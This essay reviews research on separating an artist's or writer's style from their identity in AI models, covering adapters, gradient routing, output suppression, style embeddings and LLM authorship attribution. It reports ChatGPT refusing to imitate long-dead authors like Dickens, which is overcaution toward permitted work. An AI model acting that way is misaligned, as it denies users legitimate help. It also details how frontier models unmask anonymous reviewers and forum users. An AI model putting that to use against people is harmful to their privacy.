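The first term is small when both members of a pair get the same code, so minimising it removes whatever differs between them from the code. Giving every picture the same code would also make this term small, so the second term, the entropy $H$, rewards codes that spread out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the code that best satisfies both terms holds all the information the pair shares and nothing else, although it may express the shared factors in a different form, for example on a stretched scale.

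The proof requires that each picture determine its factors uniquely, that every combination of factor values be possible, and that every varying factor have some chance of changing within a pair. The code must also be the right size. In the researchers' tests, a code that was larger than necessary also captured some of the varying factors.

For a person's style, the main difficulty is choosing the pairs. Two paintings by one artist share her brushwork, but also her name, her signature and perhaps her favourite subjects. Nothing in such pairs trains a network to separate these. Separating the style from the artist would take different pairs, such as an original and a good pastiche by someone else, but few living illustrators have enough skilled imitators to supply them. If only one person has ever worked in a style, the data contain no example of the style without the person, which violates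 the condition that every combination is possible.

A code that correctly isolates style could still allow good guesses about the person if the two are correlated. In a test with five shared and five varying factors, the learned code captured the shared ones almost perfectly. When all ten factors were independent, the code explained only 7 percent of the variation in the other five. It explained 37 percent when the factors within each group depended on one another, and 80 percent when the shared factors also partly determined the others. The network had isolated the right factors in every case, but in the last one they were enough to predict much of the rest.

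Making the pairs artificially is also less precise than the theory suggests. The researchers created pairs by altering rendered pictures of objects such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. Rotating the whole image changed the object's position as well as its orientation. Neither colour changes nor cropping reliably isolated the kind of object when used alone, but the combination did. Editing a portrait to vary the face could easily disturb the brushwork too.

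### Learning a style from a few paintings

A simpler way to keep an artist out of a model is to train it without art and then add one style from a small set of examples. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Opt-In Art* with a model called Blank Canvas Diffusion. They estimated that about a third of the images in one collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contained artwork. They aimed to train their own model only on photographs.

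The researchers started with a large collection of photographs with machine-written captions. A first filter dropped pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". A second used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to drop pictures that resembled art. This left 9.11 million photographs. They trained the image network and the decoder from scratch. For the text encoder they chose BERT, whose training data may have included text about Van Gogh but none of his pictures, because it was trained only on text.

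The filter removed most of the art, but not all of it. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 images and found art in 315 before filtering and in 71 or 72 afterwards (the paper gives both figures). At that rate, about 65,000 images containing art remained in the full set. The art left in the sample was mostly sculptures, logos and installations, with no paintings. Finding no paintings in 10,000 images is still consistent with up to about 2,700 in the full set.

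Another test makes it unlikely that Blank Canvas has a hidden store of Van Gogh paintings. Textual inversion searches for an input vector that makes a model produce given pictures, without changing the model's weights. When given Van Gogh's paintings as the target, it reproduced his style with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not with Blank Canvas.

The researchers then chose 17 artists, including Monet, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein, and collected 9 to 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. They trained an adapter for each artist and kept the base model's weights fixed. The caption of each painting described its subject and ended with "in the style of V\* art", where V\* was the meaningless token "sks", used in place of the artist's name.

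Two losses guide the training. With $\theta$ for the fixed weights, $\theta'$ for the adapter, $c$ for the plain caption and $c^*$ for the caption with the added phrase, they are

$$L_{\text{style}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(x_t, c^*, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{content}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

The style loss is the usual diffusion objective, applied to the paintings with their full captions. The content loss drops the style phrase from the caption and trains the adapted model to match the base model's prediction. This keeps the adapter from making every picture look like a Monet, so it has to learn to associate the style with the phrase.

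Training minimises $L_{\text{style}} + 50\,L_{\text{content}}$, where the content loss penalises changes to ordinary pictures. In a test on restyling existing pictures, leaving out the content loss cut the style score from 0.29 to 0.14, presumably because the adapter no longer had to learn how the paintings differ from photographs.

The style score comes from a separate network that compares each new picture with the artist's real paintings. For new pictures made from text prompts, the averages over the 17 artists were:

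| Base model | Source of the style | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank Canvas | Adapter trained on 9 to 50 paintings | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Artist's name in the prompt | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | StyleAligned, with one reference picture | 0.47 |
| Blank Canvas | StyleAligned, with one reference picture | 0.22 |

StyleAligned makes a new picture imitate a reference picture without extra training. It worked very well on a model that had seen millions of artworks and poorly on one that had not.

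People's judgements followed the same order. Participants saw three paintings by an artist and two generated pictures. They preferred the Blank Canvas adapter to Stable Diffusion with the artist's name 76.2 percent of the time, but to StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion only 31.5 percent of the time. The whole study, which also covered restyling, collected 2,242 usable responses from 42 people.

The 76.2 percent figure somewhat overstates the adapter's advantage, because the adapter had trained on selected works by the artist while the other model was given only the artist's name. Training the same kind of adapter on both base models is a fairer test of whether earlier exposure to art matters. In the restyling task, participants rated the two about equally. StyleAligned's lead still shows that a model trained on a large amount of art can do more with a single example.

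Blank Canvas performed worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a general image model, with an FID of 23.60 against 12.54 on a standard set of everyday pictures. It was also trained on far fewer images, so the lack of art in its training data is not the only possible cause.

This is the most encouraging result so far for the title question. The adapter learned a recognisable style from a few dozen works at most, without the artist's name, biography or remaining paintings. Detaching the adapter removes everything it learned, because the base model's weights never changed. Methods that edit a finished model cannot guarantee such complete removal. However, the style score does not distinguish a new picture from a near-copy of a training painting, so an adapter may have stored parts of the works it trained on.

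The adapter's pictures also revealed whose style it had learned. With permission, the researchers trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny and showed him the results. He found the compositions weak, but said that people who knew his work would recognise it if the pictures appeared online. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

The same experiment suggests that artists can't rely on staying out of the training data to protect their style. If 11 paintings are enough, anyone who can download that many can add the style later. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and suggest that rules about training data may have to be combined with rules about attribution and consent. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that altering images before publishing them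 is not a dependable defence either, and its imitations needed only 18 images per artist. By October 2026, adding a style after training was ordinary enough to serve as a baseline in *Salvation Lies Within* (2026), which trained a separate adapter for each style on FLUX.2, a much newer image generator, with 1,000 updates per adapter.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network

An adapter keeps what is learned from one artist's work separate because the base model learned nothing from her. Developers of large language models can rarely arrange this because they train on text by millions of people at once. Gradient routing is an attempt to get a similar separation within a single training run.

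Training normally adjusts every weight after each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block this adjustment in chosen parts of the network, depending on the example. If $a$ is the activation of a neuron, they replace it with

$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" passes the value on but blocks the training signal that comes back. The neuron therefore gives the same output whatever $m$ is, but learns from the example only when $m = 1$. A developer can set $m$ for each example to choose which part of the network learns from it, and can later delete that part.

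In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the model learn only through one chosen number in the activations of its middle and later layers. That number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted learning on those words. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful, the model also relies on that part for related material, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn.

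Absorption is routing's main advantage over filtering, because labels are never complete. In another test, the team tried to remove forest stories from a small model. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more than filtering out the labelled ones did. But the model got worse at other stories, and more so as the team routed more data. In a model with 700 million weights, deleting the virology region at first hurt performance on ordinary text even more than on virology text, and the team had to repair the damage with a short round of further training.

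Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking. They reserve a small compartment in every layer and treat the training text in three ways. The example here is their attempt to remove biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia:

| Training text | Compartment while the model predicts | Weights that change |
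|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Compartment only |
| Labelled as other topics | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second row gives the model practice at working without the compartment, which it has to do after training, when the researchers set the compartment's weights to zero.

The model had 254 million weights, and biology made up 3.7 percent of its training text. At the same level of general performance, it lost more biology knowledge than models trained on filtered text, though its training method reduced computing efficiency by about 5 percent. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues trained the model on biology again. It needed 350 steps to regain the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and was then treated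 with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 50.

They also removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but these models are tiny, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

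Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later worked at a larger scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, adding a removable module for each of several kinds of dangerous knowledge. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching modules off gave roughly the same result as training separate models on filtered data. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used the method in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

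Two other studies bear on whether the separation has to come early. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models that researchers trained with selective gradient masking for between 0 and 100 percent of the training steps, to vary how separate the unwanted subject was from the rest of the models' knowledge. As its title indicates, unlearning did more collateral damage where the two were more entangled. This directly supports the view, since the models differed in how they were trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge in an existing model into removable parts. Gradient masking alone worked badly, and after the researchers deleted those parts, the model still answered 68.4 percent of the questions on a test of such knowledge. Adding two other mechanisms left less of the knowledge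 behind, so late separation may be difficult but not hopeless.

None of these tests of routing and masking involved a person or a style. They removed digits, forests, Spanish, biology and virology, which differ from the remaining data in vocabulary or subject, whereas a novelist uses much the same vocabulary as other novelists. The closest evidence comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who studied stories that a model had memorised through repetition and that were of the same kind as the rest of its training set. When they confined the repeated stories to certain neurons by masking gradients, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Deleting those neurons made it worse still, because the rest of the network depended on them.

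Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets the shared neurons learn from every story. Each repeated text also gets its own small set of extra neurons, which are active only when that text appears. Details specific to the text collect there, while other texts keep overwriting any traces in the shared neurons. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap between memorised and new stories, with no loss in general performance. This partly separates stored works from skill. We can infer little about style from this result, since a style recurs across many texts and would probably settle in the shared neurons.

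A developer could give the novelist her own compartment and route all her books to it. Deleting it might remove her style, plots and name together, and absorption might remove some of her imitators too. This would separate her from other writers, but her style would still be tied to everything else about her. To keep only her style, the developer would need labels marking which features of each page are style and which are not, and the same problem arises with paired examples. The developer would also have to know before training which writers would object.

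Even a perfect deletion would not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to be possible, as it already is with models trained on filtered data. For a novelist, pasting in a chapter could be enough.

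## The view that controlling the output is enough

Because users can supply a style in the prompt, companies have a reason to control what their services produce, regardless of which styles their models have learned. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter prompts and outputs, or change the model's activations while it runs. The argument for relying on these controls alone is that a style stored in a model's weights harms no one until an imitation reaches an audience.

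### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that often go by the same name. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, which only retraining without that data can guarantee. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely or blocks them before users see them. By this definition, most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression, even those that edit weights, because they don't guarantee that the original data no longer influence the model.

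Neither goal guarantees the other. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it contained people's own photographs in which he appeared. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a picture that resembled him. Deleting more data would make this less likely, but it's hard to know how much to delete. To remove Spiderman, a developer could delete comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue, but this would also remove a great deal unrelated to Spiderman.

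Suppression has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the information in the weights, where an unusual prompt may bring it out. Researchers have found that safety training can hide memorised books without removing them.

Bogen and colleagues expect both approaches to remain imperfect, and they don't argue that output control is sufficient. But their analysis supports that view in one respect. Removing a person's data may not stop a model from producing output she objects to, so the company will need some form of suppression anyway. Voice cloning is the clearest case, because a user can supply the recording with the request.

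European privacy law offers a partial precedent. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. However, Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may be no remedy for people who object to the use of their data in the first place.

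### What ChatGPT refuses

OpenAI first applied this approach to pictures. In June 2023, its deputy general counsel said the company would soon stop users from creating works in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary" (Law360, 2023). The company's image model, DALL·E 3, has such a rule.

ChatGPT's refusals to imitate writers came later and soon extended to dead authors. On July 15, 2026, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By July 27, ChatGPT was also refusing requests from the technology site Ars Technica to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (Jonás G., 2026) describes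 the chatbot still refusing such requests in August.

It is unclear exactly where OpenAI draws the line. When a reporter asked for a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, ChatGPT answered that her works were still under copyright. The Next Web infers that the rule now covers every author still in copyright, but that doesn't explain the refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) found that ChatGPT would still write like Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe. OpenAI's published specification for its models, last issued in December 2025, had no rule on imitating authors in text.

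ChatGPT's refusals are worded more consistently. It declines to reproduce an author's "exact style" and offers broader qualities instead. A request for Stephen King's style gets an original story built on small-town dread. Hajdari reported that a request for John Steinbeck's style produced a 750-word story about the Depression, with what ChatGPT called "stark naturalism, economic hardship, vivid rural landscapes".

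These substitutes show that ChatGPT still associates King's name with his style, because otherwise it could not offer small-town dread in response to the name. The refusal limits how closely the output follows that association. It does not change the stored works and facts, and likeness hardly arises in written text.

Recognisability is the part most likely to change, because a story with only a few of Steinbeck's broad qualities could be by many writers. Hajdari mentions early tests in which the substitutes read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs and little flow. This is weak evidence. A blind comparison like the one by Chakrabarty and colleagues would better test whether readers still recognise the author.

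A user whom ChatGPT turns down can also try another company's model, so one company's refusal protects an author only on its own service. In No Latency's audit, Google's Gemini imitated living authors without caveats, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so with caveats, and only ChatGPT and Perplexity refused.

### Removing a style while the picture forms

A refusal also leaves the user without the picture or text they wanted. An image service might prefer to draw the requested flower without Van Gogh's style. *DICE* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a method that does this during generation, without changing the model's weights.

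DICE starts from the user's prompt and has the image generator work on three related pictures:

- The anchor $A$ has the unwanted style and the wanted content, such as "a flower in the style of Van Gogh".
- The positive $P$ has the same style and different content, such as "a road in the style of Van Gogh".
- The negative $N$ has the same content and a different style, such as "a flower in the style of Monet".

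The program extracts features from an early layer of the network for each small patch of each picture. Because a flower may sit in different places in different pictures, it first matches every patch of the anchor with the most similar patch in each of the other two. It then looks for a direction $u$ in the features that the anchor shares with the positive but not with the negative, by maximising

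$$\rho(u) = \frac{u^{T}\,\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^{T}\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

Each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, which records how features vary together across the matched patches. The numerator is large for directions that the two Van Goghs share. In the denominator, $\Sigma_{AA}$ corrects for the anchor's own variation, and the other term penalises directions that the two flowers share. The researchers set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to 1.

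Suppose there are only three features, each with variance 1 in the anchor and unrelated to the others. Brushwork has a covariance of 0.8 with the positive and 0.1 with the negative, so its score is $0.64/(1 + 0.01) \approx 0.63$. The flower's shape has covariances of 0.1 and 0.9, so its score is $0.01/(1 + 0.81) \approx 0.006$. The third feature, a yellow tint, varies in much the same way in all three pictures, with covariances of 0.8 and 0.9. Without the penalty, it would tie with brushwork at 0.64, but the penalty lowers its score to 0.35.

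Real features overlap, so the program has to search for the best directions. Setting the derivative to zero turns the search into a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve:

$$\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u = \rho\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u$$

Each solution gives a direction and its score. A style has several components, such as colour and brushwork, so DICE keeps a set of the highest-scoring directions as the columns of a matrix $U$. Between 12 and 21 directions worked best. Using fewer left traces of the style, and using more caused visible flaws.

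DICE then subtracts part of the style from the keys and values in the self-attention layers:

$$K' = K - \gamma\,K U U^{T}, \qquad V' = V - \gamma\,V U U^{T}$$

The strength $\gamma$ varies across the picture, so the program removes more from a swirling sky than from a plain object. Removing brushwork can blur outlines, because strokes are often densest at the edges of objects. To compensate, the program swaps the roles of the positive and the negative, finds directions for content in the same way, and strengthens those directions in the queries, which have more influence on layout.

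Zhang and colleagues tested DICE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the styles of Van Gogh, Adrian Ghenie and Chuck Close. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched phrases naming only the artist and phrases naming only the content. These are the averages over five wordings of each:

| Method | Match with the artist (lower is better) | Match with the content (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
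| Unedited model | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| SPEED | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| MACE | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| ESD-x | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| DICE | 28.5 | 28.3 |

ESD-x removed the most style, and DICE's advantage on content is small. The content score is also an imperfect measure of preservation. All four methods scored higher on it than the unedited model, presumably because a plain picture of a road matches the words "a road" better than a Van Gogh does. On a second measure, based on visual differences between pictures, DICE was much better than MACE at removing style and slightly worse than ESD.

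The practical advantage is clearer. Separating the style with DICE adds only about three seconds, so a service could respond to a new artist's objection without editing or retraining its model.

But DICE works only because the model can already imitate the artist. It uses that ability to make the anchor and the positive, and the prompts for both need a name. If a user asks for thick, swirling strokes without mentioning Van Gogh, DICE has no obvious name to use.

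Filters also depend on information about what they block. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to identify Spiderman to block pictures of him, and it has probably learned to do so from pictures of him. Even if a developer removed him from the image model, the service would still contain information about him in its filter. Blocking a private person's face or voice could likewise mean keeping it on file.

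### Why the law points towards outputs

US copyright protects particular expression, such as a paragraph or an image, but not style itself. An imitation can still infringe if it is "substantially similar" to an existing work. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed authors to pursue claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to refuse an "exact style" and offer a general mood instead. This can't remove the risk completely, because courts judge similarity case by case and no program can apply their test reliably.

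Names, voices and likenesses have separate protection, mostly under state laws on the right of publicity. A dispute over the writing tool Grammarly shows that style may matter little in such cases. Its "Expert Review" feature offered feedback "inspired by" named writers and academics, including Stephen King and Carl Sagan, without their consent. The journalist Julia Angwin became lead plaintiff in a New York class action over the commercial use of their names. According to BusinessGhana, she said the edits attributed to her made sentences worse, so she was objecting to the use of her name on advice she had never given, even if the tool imitated her badly.

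Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, at first offered people a way to opt out, then withdrew the feature in March 2026. Its chief executive apologised but called the legal claims "without merit" and said the company would fight them. The feature relied on other companies' language models, so Superhuman could stop using Angwin's name without anyone removing what those models had learned about her, as someone who holds the output view would expect.

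Music makes the problem harder because a song can have a recognisable voice without including a name. On November 6, 2026, the owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno, an AI song-generation company, in federal court in California. They sued under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses from unauthorised imitation, including by AI. Henderson (2026) reported in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples. Eminem sued Suno separately for copyright infringement, according to So (2026) in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*.

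Suno responded that it does not allow prompts that name specific artists or songs and that outside companies help it screen uploaded recordings and lyrics. If the recordings do imitate Presley's voice, and Suno was already blocking his name when the plaintiffs obtained them, blocking a name is not enough to prevent a likeness. Henderson's report came five days after the case was filed, before the court had tested either side's account.

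The musician Jason Isbell and others filed another suit in Massachusetts in September 2026 that directly concerns the link between a musician's name and the output. They allege that Suno built a "name-indexed" product in which entering a musician's name produces music that draws on that musician. According to their lawyers at Korein Tillery (2026), they rely on publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data, and make no copyright claims.

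However, the law covers more than outputs. Presley's rights holders also want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies of their works, including those in its datasets, and even a perfect output filter would not satisfy that demand.

### Who controls the weights

The main objection to this view is that the weights still contain what the model learned about the person, and anyone who has the weights or trains them further can access it. A user who runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 at home can leave out DICE as easily as they can turn off a filter.

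Defenders can reply that a hosted service controls both the weights and the output. ChatGPT's users can't download the model or remove its filters, and if an imitation gets past one safeguard, OpenAI can add another to block it. For such a service, what the model could do under someone else's control matters only if the weights leak or the company lets customers change them.

Some companies let customers change a model's weights by fine-tuning it. Chakrabarty and colleagues got their most convincing imitations by fine-tuning GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has never published, on authors' complete works. To prevent this, a company would have to check customers' training files as carefully as their prompts. Even then, no control on the service can stop a user from revising ChatGPT's story of small-town dread by hand and selling it under Stephen King's name.

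## The view that a distinctive style gives the person away

Readers who know Stephen King's novels may recognise his style in an imitation that leaves out his name, and so may a language model. Sceptics conclude that engineers can't remove the person and keep the style, because an individual style identifies its writer like a signature. They argue that an imitation nobody can trace to the writer has lost what made the style individual.

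Some definitions of style come close to assuming that it identifies the person. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) follows the linguists Crystal and Davy, who include in style the "occasional linguistic idiosyncrasies which characterize an individual's uniqueness". Linguists call one person's way of using language an *idiolect*. It includes vocabulary, sentence structure and the ordering of ideas. A combination of fairly common habits can make an idiolect distinctive, even if no single habit is unique to that person.

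### How common habits add up

Suppose 10,000 people could have written an anonymous story, all equally likely at first. The odds that one particular novelist wrote it are 1 to 9,999. A reader then checks for nine habits, such as opening sentences with "perhaps" or leaving out the comma before "and". Each is three times as likely in a text by her as in a text by someone else. If the story has all nine, and the habits are independent of one another, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three for each:

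$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 3^9 = \frac{19{,}683}{9{,}999} \approx 1.97$$

The odds are now about 2 to 1 in her favour, a probability of 66 percent, although none of the habits is rare. A tenth habit would raise the odds to almost 6 to 1.

Real habits are seldom independent, so a long list of markers can look much more convincing than it is. Someone who writes long sentences will probably also use more semicolons and more subordinate clauses. If the nine habits form three groups of three, and the members of a group always occur together, the story contains only three pieces of evidence. Together they multiply the odds by 27, to about 1 to 370. In a milder case, where the second and third habits in a group each multiply the odds by only 1.5, the odds end up at roughly 1 to 33.

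The result also depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the true author is among them, two factors that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point to in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. If that chance is only one in two, the nine independent habits leave about an even chance that the novelist wrote the story.

Identifying a writer takes less evidence when there are fewer candidates. Five of the habits would give odds of 1 to 41 among 10,000 writers, but about 2.5 to 1 in her favour among 100. So an imitation watered down to five of her habits for safety might not identify her to the general public, but could still do so to readers of a small genre who can think of only a hundred likely authors. The four missing habits would make her a less likely match, but readers may not notice that they are missing.

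### What style embeddings learn from authorship

Programs that compare thousands of writers usually rely on style embeddings instead of a list of habits, and they learn these from texts by the same author. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, began with 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. For a document $i$ and another document $j$ by the same person, training reduces

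$$-\log \frac{e^{\,r_i \cdot r_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,r_i \cdot r_k/\tau}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the document's vector, scaled to length one so that the dot product measures similarity. The sum runs over the documents in the comparison, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the comparison has two documents, one by the same author with a similarity of 0.8 and one by somebody else with 0.6, the fraction is 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1 by moving the author's texts closer together and other people's further away.

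Like training on pairs of paintings by one artist, this training does nothing to separate an author's style from her favourite subjects. Man and colleagues give the example of a program that attributes a story to Arthur Conan Doyle because it is detective fiction.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how misleading it can be to rely on subject matter to identify style. They trained a classifier to tell apart two English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles. When the training passages from each translation were different, the classifier scored 94.9 percent on test data arranged the same way, but only 55.3 percent, little better than guessing, when the test passages were the same for both translations. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored between 86 and 89 percent under every test arrangement,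 which shows that it could learn style when subject matter didn't distinguish the translations.

Novelists rarely rewrite one another's books, so researchers have to approximate this control. Man and colleagues first searched for texts by different authors that shared many words, to use as contrasting examples. They then collected 132,000 harder pairs, some by one author on different topics and others by different authors on similar topics. One network turned each document into a style code and another turned it into a content code. A third was trained to rebuild the document from both codes. It was also trained to predict whether two documents had the same author from their style codes, and whether they had the same topic from their content codes, and to generate a written explanation for each answer.

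In tests on texts from five sources, including board-game reviews, news articles and how-to guides, the right author was among the program's first eight guesses 72.2 percent of the time. The figure was 52.7 percent after the first stage of training alone, and 58.3 percent when a single code had to hold both style and content. Separating style from content helps a program recognise authors when topics are misleading.

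But these scores rate a style code by how well it identifies the author, so they can't define style apart from the author. Anything constant across her texts counts as style, including her country's spelling or an opinion she keeps repeating. By construction, the program would tend to attribute to her any new text that scores as close to her style, so the scores can't show that a model has kept her style without leaving her recognisable.

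Researchers can avoid the circle by deciding beforehand what counts as style. StyleDistance, an embedding built this way, learns from artificial pairs of texts that vary chosen features separately from the topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models and found that none was best at everything. A version of LUAR, which learns from same-author pairs, scored 77.6 at finding texts by the same author, against 49.6 for StyleDistance. At ordering texts by style, StyleDistance scored 44.0 and LUAR 19.8. Recognising authors and measuring stylistic features are evidently different skills, so a style may be partly separable from the person. However, a list of features describes the novelist's style only after someone has set the values to match her writing.

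One author's style may also need several descriptions. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia text, allowing each writer up to seven clusters of style vectors. One cluster was best for only 21 percent of them, while 61 percent needed two to four and the rest needed more. Some clusters may reflect topics, although the extra clusters also improved attribution with two embeddings built to resist topic. So a model could copy the style of the novelist's emails faithfully and produce nothing that readers of her novels would recognise.

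### Naming the author of a single text

Style embeddings can identify only people whose writing samples the program has. On December 1, 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text* that current language models can often identify an author without being given samples. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, tools, other writing samples or list of candidates.

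The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A co-chair of the conference's programme ran this test alone, to keep the reviews from the rest of the team. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, or 50 percent if the name had to match exactly. The figure was 49 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 38 for Gemini 4 Argon, 22 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

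As expected, Fable was more accurate with a smaller pool of candidates. When the researchers added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent. The highest possible score was 84 percent, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

Desai and colleagues also collected new public writing posted after Opus 5.5's release in September 2026. Fable found the username behind 31 percent of 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. It was right 69 percent of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, but only 2 percent of the time for people with no such activity. Very active users also wrote more of the comments, so the share of people Fable identified at least once was lower, at 26 percent.

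The gap was even wider for fiction. Fable correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4 percent of stories by writers with no profile there. It also did better on longer stories, correctly attributing 14 percent of those under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, as one would expect if longer texts contain more markers.

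A user can often tell from Fable's stated confidence which answers to trust. When Fable gave a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time on the public texts. It seldom refused to answer when the researchers queried it through a programming interface (API), but it refused far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### Style or subject matter

These results support the sceptical view only if the models identified people by how they wrote, and the texts contain plenty of other clues. For example, some reviewers cite their own papers. Fable identified who wrote 80 percent of the public reviews with such a citation and 17 percent of those without one. But only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained one.

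A model might also identify a person from the topic. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who had reviewed it. It was right for 2 percent of the reviews, compared with 28 percent when it read the review itself, so the paper's topic explains little of the success with reviews. Topic explains more of the success with research papers. Opus named a co-author for 53 percent of 34 papers from the title and abstract alone, and for 76 percent from the full text. Not all of that difference is due to style, because the full text also adds content such as methods and references.

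The models' own explanations mix style and subject matter. When Fable recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation cited "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". For the ICML reviews, its explanations tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research when its answers were correct, and focused on the format of the review when they were wrong. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an experiment that changes the text is better evidence.

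Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. They made two rewrites of each text, and Opus 5.5 again tried to name the author:

| Texts | Author named, original | Author named, rewritten | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
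| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

If the models relied only on content, a rewrite that preserved it should have made no difference. The large fall for private reviews is therefore good evidence that wording matters, at least for those six people. The small fall for papers fits the earlier finding that their topics reveal a lot about who wrote them. The result for stories is surprising, since style ought to matter most in fiction. For 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus, it named the right author for 32 of the originals and for 27.5 on average after rewriting. The experiment doesn't show whether plots and themes identified these authors or the rewriting left much of their style in place.

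Rewriting is thus only a partial defence. A tool that targets the author's specific habits could do better. *I Am No One* (2026) describes one that first has a language model summarise the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five sample texts to identify what to change. However, such a tool must learn a person's style before it can hide it.

### Recognition depends on having read the person

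In the example with nine habits, the reader knew how often the novelist used each one. Without those frequencies, the reader would have had nothing to multiply. A model with no exposure to her writing could detect that a text is unusual, but could not identify her as its author.

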